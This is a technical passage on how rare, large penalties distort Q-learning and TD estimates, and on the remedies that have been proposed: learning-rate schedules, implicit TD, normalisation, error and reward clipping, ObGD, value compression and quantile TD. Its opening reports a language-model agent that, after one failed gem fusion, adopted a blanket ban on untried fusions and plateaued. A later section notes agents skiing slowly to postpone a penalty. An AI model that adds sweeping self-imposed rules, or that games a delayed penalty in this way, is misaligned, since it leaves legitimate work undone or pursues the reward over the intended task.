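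A language-model agent in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) fell into a similar trap without any numerical estimates. In a game about combining gems, it had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. A later version of its prompt prohibited all fusions in the two higher tiers, including combinations it had never tried. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three of its five scored episodes. This single run does not establish that the rule caused the plateau. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis describe another variant, in which people attend to only some features and so never get the information that would correct their beliefs.

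Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. One gives more weight to rewards from actions the agent was unlikely to choose. The other adds a bonus of ρ√(log t/N) to the estimate of an action tried N times in t steps, where ρ scales the bonus, so the estimates of neglected actions gradually rise. Both are proven to remove the risk aversion under certain conditions, although the reweighting works only with two actions and enough exploration.

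The bonus has to be large enough to offset the penalty's effect on the action's average. Suppose an action has paid 0 nine times and −1,000 once, so its average is −100, and the alternative is worth −1. The agent won't try the action again until its bonus reaches about 99. With ρ = 2, a value from Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the bonus after a million steps is only about 2.4. To reach 99 by then, ρ would have to be about 84.

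That much optimism would also make the agent keep trying actions that really are bad. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, work out this trade-off for a family of algorithms that use such bonuses. Larger bonuses reduce the downward bias but increase regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best action. With a standard bonus, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks as 1/√(log T) over T steps for every action except the single best action, if there is one. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces it by only about 30%.

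## Is a smaller learning rate, or one scaled to the features, enough?

A smaller learning rate reduces how much each penalty changes the weights, but if penalties are rare, an accurate estimate needs a tiny rate and about 100,000 visits. Scaling the learning rate to the features prevents an update from overshooting its target, but it does little to limit the effect of an extreme target because the scaling does not depend on the reward.

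### Penalties that recur

Most failures, unlike a freak penalty, can happen again, so the estimate should weight them by how often they occur. Suppose the isolated action from the freak-penalty example now gives a reward of −L with probability p on each visit, and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.001 and L = 1,000, the true Q-value is −1.

With a constant learning rate, the estimate is correct on average, but it drops by about αL at each penalty and then climbs back. Each visit changes it to (1 − α)Q + αy, where y is the new target. The first term has (1 − α)² times the old variance V, and the second adds α² times the variance of the target, which is p(1 − p)L². In the long run, V stays the same from one visit to the next, so

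V = (1 − α)²V + α²p(1 − p)L²

V = α/(2 − α) · p(1 − p)L²

Here p(1 − p)L² is 999. A plain average of n targets would have a variance of 999/n, so the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of the targets from (2 − α)/α visits.

| Learning rate α | Standard deviation of the estimate | Equivalent number of visits averaged | Visits to remove 90% of a starting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.25 | 19 | 22 |
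| 0.01 | 2.24 | 199 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 1,999 | 2,302 |
| 0.00002 | 0.10 | 99,999 | about 115,000 |

Even at α = 0.001, the typical fluctuation is 71% of the true value, because an average over 2,000 visits contains only about two penalties and may by chance contain none or five. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 requires averaging over about 100 penalties, or 100,000 visits. Cutting the noise tenfold requires a learning rate about 100 times smaller, which makes all learning about 100 times slower, even from ordinary rewards.

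The standard deviation also doesn't show how lopsided the errors are. At α = 0.1, the effect of a penalty fades to less than 1 within 44 visits, and the chance of no penalty in 44 visits is 0.999⁴⁴, or about 96%. So the action's estimated value is slightly too high on about 96% of visits and far too low on most of the rest.

A rare, large penalty is much noisier than a common, small one with the same mean. If the penalty were 10 with probability 0.1, the true Q-value would still be −1, but the standard deviation at α = 0.1 would be 0.69 instead of 7.25.

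### Learning rates that shrink

With a learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit, which makes the estimate a plain average, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 after about 100,000 visits and keeps falling. With any constant rate, the estimate never stops fluctuating, so the standard deviation eventually stops falling.

The drawback is that the estimate becomes slow to change. Suppose the probability of failure doubles after 100,000 visits, so the true value becomes −2. After another 100,000 visits, the average is only about −1.5. A learner with a constant rate of 0.001 would cover 90% of the change in about 2,300 visits, although its estimate would be noisier.

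In Q-learning the targets change even in a fixed environment, because they contain estimates that are still improving. In the never-ending task with a single constant feature and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies the starting error by 1 − 0.1α. Removing 90% of that error takes about five billion steps with α = 1/n, about 900 with α = 1/n^0.7, and about 230 with a constant α of 0.1.

A rate such as 1/n^0.7 is a reasonable compromise because it meets the two usual requirements for convergence. The sum of the learning rates must be infinite, so that the estimate can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. Rates of α₁/nˢ meet both if s is above 1/2 and at most 1. Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025), in *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, prove error bounds for a modified form of TD learning with such rates.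 When s = 1, the bounds require a large enough α₁ and conditions on the features or the environment, neither of which is needed when s is between 1/2 and 1.

### Scaling the learning rate to the features

An update overshoots its target if α‖φ‖² is above 1, as it is on the fatal Pacman move. Because ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared features, a learning rate that is safe when the features are small can make updates overshoot badly when they are large.

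Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give an example in which this causes divergence without any reward at all. A single state always leads back to itself, its one feature is 10, the reward is always 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The update is

w ← w + 0.5 × (0.9 × 10w − 10w) × 10 = −4w

The correct weight is 0, but any other starting weight quadruples in size and changes sign at every step. A learning rate below 0.2 would prevent this, but the designer would have to know the size of the features to choose it.

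Normalised least mean squares, a method from signal processing that dates from the 1960s, divides the learning rate by ‖φ‖². If the designer wants each update to remove a fraction η of the error, the update must satisfy αδ‖φ‖² = ηδ, so

α = η/‖φ‖²

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to neural networks that learn from one experience at a time. They choose how far an update should move the prediction, then solve for the step size that approximately achieves this. For a linear Q-learner without eligibility traces or other scaling, their rule is exactly normalised least mean squares. With traces, one update changes many recent predictions, so they choose the step size to limit the combined change. They report that their method often performs as well as methods that store and reuse past experiences.

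Implicit TD, the modified form that Kim and colleagues analyse, reaches a similar result by a different route. It calculates the current estimate in the TD error with the new weights instead of the old ones. This sounds circular, but the equation is easy to solve. Let the update add cφ to the weights. That raises the current estimate by c‖φ‖², so the error becomes δ − c‖φ‖², and c must satisfy

c = α(δ − c‖φ‖²)

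c = αδ/(1 + α‖φ‖²)

The effective learning rate is therefore α/(1 + α‖φ‖²). The update removes a fraction α‖φ‖²/(1 + α‖φ‖²) of the error. This fraction is always below 1, so the update cannot overshoot. In Lee and Lim's example, the effective rate is 0.5/51, and each step multiplies the weight by about 0.90 instead of −4.

On the fatal Pacman move, ‖φ‖² is 1.25, so a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.1/(1 + 0.1 × 1.25), or 0.089. The food weight falls from 4.0 to −18.3, compared with −21.05 under the ordinary update. The learning rate above which the weight turns negative rises from about 0.0160 to about 0.0163.

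### Importance weights and large penalties

A third way of limiting the step was designed for importance weights, which make some examples count more than others. An importance weight of h multiplies the ordinary update by h, which can move the estimate far past its target. Karampatziakis and Langford proposed a remedy for supervised learning in 2011, and Tian adapted it to TD learning in a 2018 master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Extending the Sliding-step Technique of Stochastic Gradient Descent to Temporal Difference Learning*.

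The sliding-step technique divides one update into k small ones, each with a learning rate of αh/k, and recalculates the error after each. Each small update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αh‖φ‖²/k. As k grows without limit, the product of these factors approaches exp(−αh‖φ‖²), so a single update with the rate

(1 − exp(−αh‖φ‖²))/‖φ‖²

has the same effect. The estimate slows down as it approaches its target and never passes it. Tian proves that sliding-step TD converges with probability one when the learner uses a table.

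The sliding step protects against a large importance weight but not against a large penalty, although both have the same effect on the ordinary update. Suppose an agent with all weights at zero makes a move with the features of the fatal Pacman move, and α = 0.004. With the ordinary update, a final reward of −1 with an importance weight of 500 lowers the estimate by 2.5, as does a final reward of −500 with no importance weight. With the sliding step, the reward of −1 lowers the estimate by only 0.92, because the estimate cannot pass −1. The reward of −500 still lowers it by 2.49, because the estimate remains far from −500.

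All these rules have the same limitation, as the fatal move shows. The table uses α = 0.1, or η = 0.1 for normalised least mean squares.

| Rule | Effective learning rate | Food weight after | Ghost weight after | New estimate for the fatal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 0.100 | −21.1 | −51.1 | −61.6 |
| Sliding step | 0.094 | −19.5 | −48.1 | −57.9 |
| Implicit TD | 0.089 | −18.3 | −45.5 | −54.7 |
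| Normalised least mean squares | 0.080 | −16.0 | −41.1 | −49.1 |

The rules differ more at much larger learning rates. With α = 10, the ordinary update would send the estimate to about −6,260, while implicit TD would stop at −463 and the sliding step at −500. But even with the sliding step, a single death would bring the estimate to −500 and the food weight close to −200. The update moves correctly towards an extreme target, and none of the three formulas contains the TD error that made the target extreme.

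They also barely reduce the noise from recurring penalties. In the example with p = 0.001 and L = 1,000, implicit TD reduces α from 0.1 to 0.091, which lowers the standard deviation from 7.25 to 6.90. Sharifnassab and colleagues also choose the step size, but they limit the influence of an extreme reward by clipping the TD error.

### Experiments and side effects

Experiments suggest that scaling the learning rate to the features can make up for a badly chosen rate. Kim and colleagues ran standard TD learning 100 times on a random walk over 11 states, with sine and cosine features and learning rates of α₁/n^0.7. The estimates closely matched the true values with α₁ = 10, but with α₁ = 30 they were far off, and the spread between runs grew by several orders of magnitude. Averaging the weights over time did not prevent this, and neither did projection, which pulls the weights back whenever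 they leave a fixed region. Implicit TD, which scales the learning rate to the features, was more stable on the random walk and on continuous control problems.

Kim, Cho and Laber (2025), in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, find the same sensitivity to the learning rate when the aim is a high average reward per step instead of a discounted total. On a process with 100 states, standard TD learned slowly at rates below 0.2, and at 1.8 its weights oscillated without improving. The implicit version worked over a much wider range of rates. However, their setting limits rewards to between 0 and 1, so these results don't show the effect of a rare, large penalty.

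Normalised least mean squares can even make a penalty more damaging, because it raises the learning rate when the features are small. Suppose a ghost catches Pacman on a move with a food feature of only 0.2 and a ghost feature of only 0.1. Then ‖φ‖² is 0.05, and η = 0.1 gives a learning rate of 2. The food weight falls from 4.0 to −196, compared with −6.0 under the ordinary update with α = 0.1. When the features are small, the weights have to change a lot to change the prediction by a fixed amount, and those weights also determine the predictions for moves with large features. Sharifnassab and colleagues mention the related danger of dividing by a number close to zero and suggest setting a minimum for the divisor.

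Scaling by the features can also change what the agent learns in the long run. Suppose one weight serves two situations that occur equally often and end the episode. A harmless one has a feature of 1 and a reward of 0, and a dangerous one has a feature of 3 and a reward of −30. No single weight fits both. The ordinary update settles where the average change is zero:

1 × (0 − w) + 3 × (−30 − 3w) = 0

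This gives w = −9 and an estimate of −27 for the dangerous situation. Normalised least mean squares divides the second term by 9, which gives w = −5 and an estimate of only −15. Implicit TD with α = 0.1 settles at w = −8.4, which approaches −9 as the learning rate shrinks.

In this example, the designer marked danger with a large feature, and normalisation reduced the influence of the dangerous situation. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation can change the solution in this way, but argue that this matters less in control problems, where the targets keep changing and the learner mainly needs to track them stably. Normalisation does not distort an isolated estimate. The penalty and the ordinary rewards arrive with the same features and get the same learning rate, so the fixed point is still the mean.

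### What the stability theorems guarantee

Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights in linear Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed bound if the agent explores in a particular way, though many researchers had long believed the weights could grow without limit. Liu and colleagues added a rate at which the weights approach the bounded region.

In the proof, the part of the update that depends on the weights pulls them back towards zero on average, with a strength proportional to their length. The rewards can push the weights outwards, but only up to a limit that depends on the largest reward. Beyond a certain distance from zero, the pull is stronger than the push, so the weights cannot keep growing.

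The guarantee comes with conditions that many practical learners don't meet:

- The agent must choose actions by a softmax rule, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates. The rule divides the estimates by the length of the weight vector when that length is above 1, so longer weights alone do not make the agent greedier. The proof excludes ε-greedy choice, because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change which action is greedy.
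- The agent also picks a random action with probability ε, which must be below (1 − γ)²/[(1 − γ)² + γ²]. This limit is about 0.012 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 for γ = 0.99.
- The learning rate must shrink over time.

Liu and colleagues ran their experiment outside these conditions, with a constant learning rate of 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The weights stayed bounded for 1,500 steps on Baird's counterexample, a small task designed to make such methods diverge. But every reward in that task is 0, so the experiment cannot show how large penalties affect the weights.

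The theorem does show how the bound depends on the penalty. For a task with S states and A actions, features of length at most 1 and a largest reward of size R, the bound on the average squared length of the weights is proportional to the square of approximately

S²A·R + (1 + γ)(SA)²

When R is large, the bound on the length of the weights grows in proportion to the penalty. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 500, this expression is 100,760, and the remaining factors raise the bound on the weights' typical length to more than 4 million. No true Q-value in such a task can exceed 500/(1 − 0.9) = 5,000 in magnitude.

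Weights can therefore be bounded and still be useless. A Pacman agent with a food weight of −196 and a ghost weight of −402 runs away from food, even though its weights are well within any such bound. The theorem rules out endless growth, but it does not guarantee that the weights settle, or that they lead to good decisions if they do.

Lee and Lim give a condition under which the averaged updates converge to a unique fixed point. For each policy the agent could follow, the average update multiplies the error in the weights by a certain matrix. The condition is that products of these matrices shrink toward zero as more matrices are multiplied, in whatever order the policies alternate. The matrices contain the features, the learning rate and the probabilities of visiting each state, but no rewards, so a larger penalty cannot break the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,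 and it assumes that the agent draws its experience from a fixed distribution.

With a constant learning rate, individual updates keep the weights fluctuating around the fixed point. Lee and Lim's bound on the remaining error grows with √α and with the largest reward. The isolated estimate above scales in the same way, since its standard deviation is about L√(αp/2) when α and p are small. Lee and Lim's bound does not account for how rare the penalty is, so it can be far larger than the actual error. With p = 0.001, the factor √(p/2) makes the actual fluctuations about 45 times smaller than L√α.

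Without such a condition, the agent may settle at the wrong fixed point even with ideal features. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) construct a task with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. One of its two features is the true Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) are correct. When the agent acts almost greedily during training, there is a second fixed point near (0, 1). They ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point between the two fixed points, and the runs split roughly equally between them.

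The difference affects the agent's behaviour. The paper's figures imply that an agent starting in the first state has an expected total discounted cost of 2.92 if it acts optimally, and 6.56 if it follows the greedy policy from the other fixed point. This example has no large penalty, since single-step costs range from 0.24 to 3.33. But a penalty that pushed the weights from near one fixed point to near the other could have a permanent effect, even though its direct contribution to the weights would fade.

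Choosing actions completely at random during training removes the wrong fixed point in this task, but this does not work in every task. In another of Mehta and Meyn's examples, with a single weight, a training policy that ignores the current estimates can leave no fixed point, or two fixed points and weights that diverge from some starting values.

Their practical advice is to train several times, estimate how well each policy performs, and keep the best. When failures are rare, that comparison also requires many test episodes. If a policy fails in one episode out of 1,000, measuring its failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100,000 episodes.

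## What is learned when each update is divided by its own error?

Dividing an update by the size of its own TD error stops a large penalty from overwhelming the weights, because every penalty then moves them equally far. But the estimate for a risky action also no longer settles at the average outcome, so the agent may accept a small chance of disaster, however severe.

### Updates that keep only the sign

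Suppose the learning rate is α/|δ| instead of α. The size of the error cancels, and the update becomes

w ← w + α sign(δ) φ

where sign(δ) is 1 for a positive error and −1 for a negative one. (If the error is zero, the weights stay as they are.) On the fatal Pacman move, with α = 0.1, this gives

food weight: 4.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.95

ghost weight: −1.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = −1.1

The ordinary update gave −21.05 and −51.1. A penalty of 10 and a penalty of 1,000,000 would both lead to 3.95 and −1.1.

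The sign update works well against a freak penalty. In the earlier example, the ordinary update with α = 0.1 needed 44 visits to recover from the single penalty of 1,000. The sign update lowers the estimate by only 0.1, and the next visit restores it.

The sign update causes problems when penalties recur. It raises an isolated estimate by α when the target is above it and lowers it by α when the target is below it. These moves cancel when half of the targets lie on each side, so the estimate settles around the median of its targets instead of their mean. In effect, the update minimises the absolute error, whose slope always has the same size, instead of the squared error.

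The action in the earlier example gives a reward of +1 on 99 of every 100 tries and −500 on the other, so its mean reward is −4.01 and its median is 1. If it gave −500 on 49 of every 100 tries, the median would still be 1.

### Clipping the error

Error clipping leaves errors between −κ and κ unchanged, and replaces larger positive errors with κ and larger negative errors with −κ. It therefore lies between the ordinary update and the sign update. With κ = 1, an error of 0.5 keeps its full effect, and an error of −501 has the same effect as an error of −1.

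To find where a clipped estimate settles, suppose an isolated action ends the episode with a reward of b, or with a penalty of L with probability p, where p is below one half. If L is large, each penalty contributes an error of −κ. Each ordinary reward contributes b − Q. The average change is zero when

(1 − p)(b − Q) − pκ = 0

Q = b − pκ/(1 − p)

The size of the penalty does not appear in this formula. Because p/(1 − p) is below 1, the ordinary error b − Q is smaller than κ, so clipping does not affect it. The formula holds as long as κ is below (1 − p)(L + b). With a larger κ, clipping has no effect near the fixed point, and the estimate settles at the mean. (If p is above one half, failure is the usual outcome, and the estimate settles near −L.)

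### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, while a safe action always pays 0. The mean of the risky action is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

so an agent that maximises expected reward should choose the safe action. With κ = 1, the clipped estimate settles at 1 − 0.01/0.99, or about 0.99. The median is 1. Both modified learners take the risk and lose about 9 points per try on average.

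An ordinary learner would also reach an estimate of 0.99 if the penalty for each failure were about 0.01 points instead of 1,000. The clipped learner would make the same choice if the penalty were a million, or if failures were more common, as long as their probability stayed below one half. At p = 0.49, the clipped estimate is still positive, at about 0.04.

The choice reverses when pκ/(1 − p) exceeds b, so here κ must exceed 99. The table also shows how each threshold would change the Pacman weights after the fatal move, with α = 0.1.

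| Threshold κ | Estimate for the risky action | Choice | Food weight after the death | Ghost weight after the death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 1.00 | Risky | 3.95 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | Risky | 3.95 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | Risky | 3.50 | −2.0 |
| 99 | 0.00 | Tie | −0.95 | −10.9 |
| 200 | −1.02 | Safe | −6.00 | −21.0 |
| 991 or more | −9.01 | Safe | −21.05 | −51.1 |

At this learning rate, every threshold high enough to get the decision right also makes the food weight negative. A smaller learning rate helps because it reduces the largest possible step, which depends on α times κ, without changing where the estimate settles, which depends only on κ. With κ = 100, the food weight stays positive if α is below 0.08, compared with 0.016 without clipping. If both examples described one task, a well-chosen threshold would allow learning about five times as fast.

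Choosing that threshold requires a rough idea of how often failure happens. If the risky action failed once in 1,000 tries, κ would have to exceed 999. Rarer failures require a higher threshold, and clipping then protects the weights less.

A clipped learner's error is hard to notice because its estimates are steady. At α = 0.1, the ordinary estimate for the risky action has a standard deviation of about 22.8, compared with about 0.023 for the clipped estimate with κ = 1. A designer who judges training by the steadiness of the estimates would therefore prefer the clipped learner. The clipped learner's error also spreads to earlier states, because the maximum in their targets selects the risky action's estimate of 0.99 instead of the safe action's 0.

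*Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) describes error clipping as a standard modification and uses it to keep very large errors from destabilising an auxiliary network.

### When failure is certain

If an action fails every time, all its targets are −L, so their mean and median are the same. Clipping then changes only how quickly an isolated estimate approaches −L. With L = 1,000, α = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, the ordinary update comes within 1 of −L after 66 visits. With κ = 1, the clipped update lowers the estimate by 0.1 per visit, so it takes 9,990 visits.

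The agent may learn to avoid the failure before its estimate reaches −100. If a safe alternative is worth 0, a single failure lowers the estimate to −0.1, and the agent then prefers the alternative. If the alternative is a long detour worth −20, the agent needs about 200 failures before it prefers it. An ordinary learner needs only one failure, because its estimate falls straight to −100.

Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, use a cliff task like Gymnasium's to argue that squared errors put too much emphasis on the value of falling. The agent only needs to learn that stepping off the cliff is worse than walking toward the goal, but a squared error makes it use much of its limited capacity to represent exactly how bad falling is. This can distort its ranking of other actions.

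The argument is convincing when stepping off the cliff always causes a fall. On slippery ground, a step along the edge might cause a fall one time in a hundred, and the size of the penalty would then determine whether the shortcut is worth taking. Shared features can create the same problem even in a deterministic environment. If an action always fails in one state and is harmless in 99 others with identical features, the learner cannot distinguish it from an action that fails 1% of the time.

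### Overshooting-bounded gradient descent

In October 2024, a new update rule for agents that learn from each experience once and then discard it included a division by the current error. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, call it overshooting-bounded gradient descent, or ObGD. Its learning rate is

min(α, 1/(c · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖z‖₁))

Here z is the eligibility trace, the fading record of recent features, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without traces, z is φ. The defaults are α = 1 and c = 2.

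For the fatal Pacman move, ‖φ‖₁ is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the learning rate is

1/(2 × 501 × 1.5) = 1/1,503 ≈ 0.00067

Multiplying the scaled learning rate by the error of −501 gives −1/3. The food weight falls from 4.0 to 3.83 and the ghost weight from −1.0 to −1.33. Any larger penalty would give the same weights.

When |δ| is at least 1, the rule divides the update by |δ|, which leaves only the sign of the error. When |δ| is below 1, the maximum equals 1, and the update stays proportional to the error. ObGD therefore combines error clipping at κ = 1 with division by the size of the features. The threshold is higher than 1 if the absolute values of the features add up to less than 0.5. For an isolated risky action with a single feature equal to 1, the estimate again settles at about 0.99, and the agent takes the risk. The full algorithm also divides rewards by a running scale, so the threshold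 of 1 corresponds to a different error size in the original units.

The rule is meant to prevent updates from overshooting their targets. An exact check would try an update, recompute the error and reduce the learning rate until the result was acceptable. That takes a lot of computation in a neural network, so Elsayed and colleagues derive an upper bound on the fraction of the error that an update removes. If each entry of γφ′ − φ is at most 1 in size, the fraction is at most α‖z‖₁. They multiply this bound by c and by max(|δ|, 1), which can lower the learning rate but never raise it, and choose the learning rate that keeps the result at or below 1.

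In a linear learner, whether an update overshoots does not depend on the size of the error. On the Pacman move, leaving out the factor max(|δ|, 1) would give a learning rate of 1/3. The update would remove about 42% of the error without overshooting, but the food weight would fall to −79.5. Dividing by the error is therefore not needed to prevent overshooting here, but it does prevent this large drop in the food weight. It also makes the fixed point independent of the size of the penalty. In a neural network, dividing by the error has another justification, because the bound assumes that the network behaves almost linearly, which requires small updates.

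The rule has done well on standard benchmarks as part of a larger set of techniques. Elsayed and colleagues used the same settings for all their tasks, and their Q-learner outperformed DQN, a widely used neural-network Q-learner, on the Atari game *Enduro*. They also report that an older streaming method diverged in continuous control tasks even with a learning rate of 10⁻¹¹.

*Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud et al., 2026) compared the same Q-learner with a version that replaced ObGD with ordinary gradient descent and computed targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. Over 26 Atari games and 100 million frames, the average score was 0.79 with ObGD and 0.59 for the modified version, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Scores varied widely between games. Training the network to also predict its own future representations lowered the average with ObGD from 0.48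 to 0.28 at 40 million frames. The prediction updates and the ObGD updates often pushed the shared weights in opposite directions. Removing the part of the prediction updates that lay along the ObGD updates raised the average to 0.61.

These results show that limiting updates can help an agent learn from a stream of experience, but not whether the agent would correctly avoid an action that usually gives a high reward and occasionally brings a very large penalty.

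### Clipping rewards in Atari games

Reward clipping, a cruder method, limits each reward to a fixed range, usually −1 to 1, before the agent computes the error. In the risky-action example, the penalty becomes −1 and the mean reward becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the agent again takes the risk. Unlike error clipping, reward clipping also prevents the agent from learning the size of a penalty that is certain.

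In Pacman, clipping would make the penalty for dying no larger than the penalty for an ordinary move. If the last food pellet is ten moves away and there is no discounting, the total clipped reward is −9 + 1 = −8 for winning and −1 for being caught on the next move. The agent would therefore learn to run into the ghost.

DQN nevertheless played many Atari games successfully with clipped rewards. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, explain that clipping made it easier to find one step size for all games, whose scores differ greatly in size. Clipping also keeps parts of a game with large rewards from dominating the training, but the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, similarly warn that clipping changes the problem and can make optimal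 play impossible to learn.

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) considers a single-throw version of *Bowling* in which the reward is the number of pins hit. After clipping, hitting one pin is worth as much as a strike, so every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. *FRESH* (2020) points out another difficulty in the real game, which can delay a reward until the end of the next turn. This makes it harder to connect the reward with the throw that earned it.

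In *Skiing*, the player loses a little reward at each step until reaching the finish, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The game deducts the penalties for missed gates together at the end. After clipping, the final penalty is at most 1, whether the player missed one gate or ten. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) concludes that reward clipping makes the game impossible to learn properly.

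That work also shows that removing the clipping is not enough. Scores in *Skiing* are negative, and higher is better:

| Player | Clips rewards? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C-DQN, the method the work proposes | No | −3,697 |
| Average human | – | −4,337 |
| Rainbow, an extension of DQN | Yes | −12,958 |
| DQN with the same settings as C-DQN | No | −29,751 |

DQN without reward clipping did far worse than Rainbow with clipping. C-DQN differs from DQN only in the loss it minimises, so the unclipped rewards helped only when the algorithm could train stably on them.

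The discount factor matters as well, because a near-optimal run lasts about 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its size. With γ = 1 − 1/500 it keeps about 37%, but the agent may still learn to ski slowly to postpone the penalty. The experiments therefore used a γ of about 1 − 1/5,000, with which the penalty keeps about 90% of its size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes the game's reward as malformed and sparse, and avoids the problem by training agents on a substitute that includes the skier's speed and orientation.

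*Observe and Look Further* proposes to compress the Q-values instead of clipping the rewards. The agent learns h(Q), where

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Large values still count for more than small ones, but much less than in proportion. Dann and Thangarajah report that this became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari.

With chance outcomes, compression can also change the decision. In the risky-action example, h(1) is about 0.424 and h(−1,000) is about −40.6. An isolated estimate settles at the mean of the compressed targets, which is

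0.99 × 0.424 − 0.01 × 40.6 ≈ 0.014

This is slightly above h(0) = 0, so the agent takes the risk. The penalty would have to exceed about 1,050 before the agent chose the safe action, compared with 99 for an ordinary learner. Still, a large enough penalty reverses the choice, which is not true of clipping with a fixed threshold.

Compressing the targets may also leave too much of the imbalance in place. Dann and Thangarajah built a game that starts as *Pong* and, once the agent scores ten points, switches to *Atlantis*, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. An agent with compressed targets made some progress in the second phase. In another version of *Pong*, where the rewards doubled each time the agent scored, an agent using the same method learned almost nothing.

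### Averaging before clipping

Patterson and colleagues suggest limiting the average error in a state instead of each individual error. They start from the Huber function, which is quadratic for errors up to κ and linear beyond that. Its slope is proportional to the clipped error, so DQN is often described as minimising a Huber loss. They object that the update does not minimise any known loss, because the targets contain estimates that change during training. They call the fixed point of clipped DQN an open question. The formula above covers only the easy case of an isolated action that ends the episode, where the targets do not depend on the weights.

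The estimate for the risky action depends on whether errors are averaged before or after clipping. If they are averaged first, the average error is −9.01 − Q. Clipping this average does not change where it equals zero, so the estimate settles at −9.01. More generally, Patterson and colleagues show that when values are stored in a table, squared, absolute and Huber functions of the average error all lead to the true values.

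The agent has to learn the average error. A second set of weights predicts the TD error from the features, using the unclipped errors as targets. The algorithm then clips this prediction to between −κ and κ and uses it in place of δ to update the main weights. A large penalty still causes a large change in the second set of weights, but it can change the main weights only by a limited amount per step. The prediction has to average over enough visits to include several penalties, because if it followed only the latest error, the method would amount to ordinary error clipping.

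When the features cannot represent the true values, the choice of error function affects where the error remains. Patterson and colleagues compared the Huber and squared-error solutions on small prediction tasks with fixed features. In one task, the first state had a 1% chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1,000, and otherwise led into a random walk over 49 states. The Huber solution was slightly more accurate on this task. In another task, whose two states shared a feature, the squared-error solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber solution. On two ordinary random walks, the squared-error solution was slightly better.

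A Huber function achieves this accuracy by allowing large average errors in a few states, which is a poor tradeoff if those states are the dangerous ones.

Patterson and colleagues prove that if the prediction of the error uses the same features as the value estimates, the fixed point is the same as for ordinary TD learning. They conclude that the main benefit of the Huber function in this setting comes during learning and not from the final solution. They also cite evidence that clipping individual TD errors, as DQN does, improves stability on some problems but not consistently on a wider range.

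### Learning many quantiles

Another way to recover the mean from sign updates is to learn several quantiles rather than only the median. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, analyse a method that keeps m predictions for each state. Prediction θᵢ estimates the value below which a fraction τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m) of returns fall. For an action that ends the episode, θᵢ rises by ατᵢ when the reward is above it and falls by α(1 − τᵢ) when the reward is below it. The average of the m predictions estimates the mean.

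With m = 128, the lowest prediction for the risky action has τ₁ ≈ 0.004. Because 1% of outcomes are failures, this prediction settles at −1,000. The other 127 settle at about 1, so the average is

(127 − 1,000)/128 ≈ −6.8

With m = 100 predictions, the average is exactly −9.01, and the agent correctly chooses the safe action. With fewer than 50, even the lowest prediction estimates a quantile above the worst 1% of outcomes, so all of them settle at 1 and the agent takes the risky action. In general, the method detects a failure of probability p only if m is larger than about 1/(2p).

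Rowland and colleagues prove that when rewards lie in a bounded range, the error of the final estimate is at most the width of that range divided by 2m(1 − γ)². As m grows, the error approaches zero even if the rewards are unbounded, provided their mean is finite.

Bounded updates can take a long time to reach an extreme value. With m = 128 and α = 0.1, the lowest prediction for the risky action falls by only about 0.0006 per visit on average. If it starts at 1, it needs about 210,000 visits to bring the average of all the predictions below zero.

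Rowland and colleagues tested milder randomness than this. They compared the accuracy of quantile TD and ordinary TD after 1,000 updates in nine small table-based environments, using a range of learning rates. Quantile TD was more accurate when rewards came from an exponential distribution, which occasionally gives unusually large values, and when only the transitions were random. Ordinary TD was far more accurate when everything was deterministic. Quantile TD also lost less accuracy when the learning rate was too large.

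### A threshold that grows

A fixed threshold biases the estimate, but Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) prove in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that linear TD learning recovers the correct values if the threshold increases at a suitable rate. They also call their method clipping, but it drops an update if the length of δφ exceeds the threshold, instead of shrinking it.

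The proof concerns the value of a fixed policy and makes several assumptions:

- The states form a chain that can reach every state, does not cycle with a fixed period, and settles into a stable long-run pattern.
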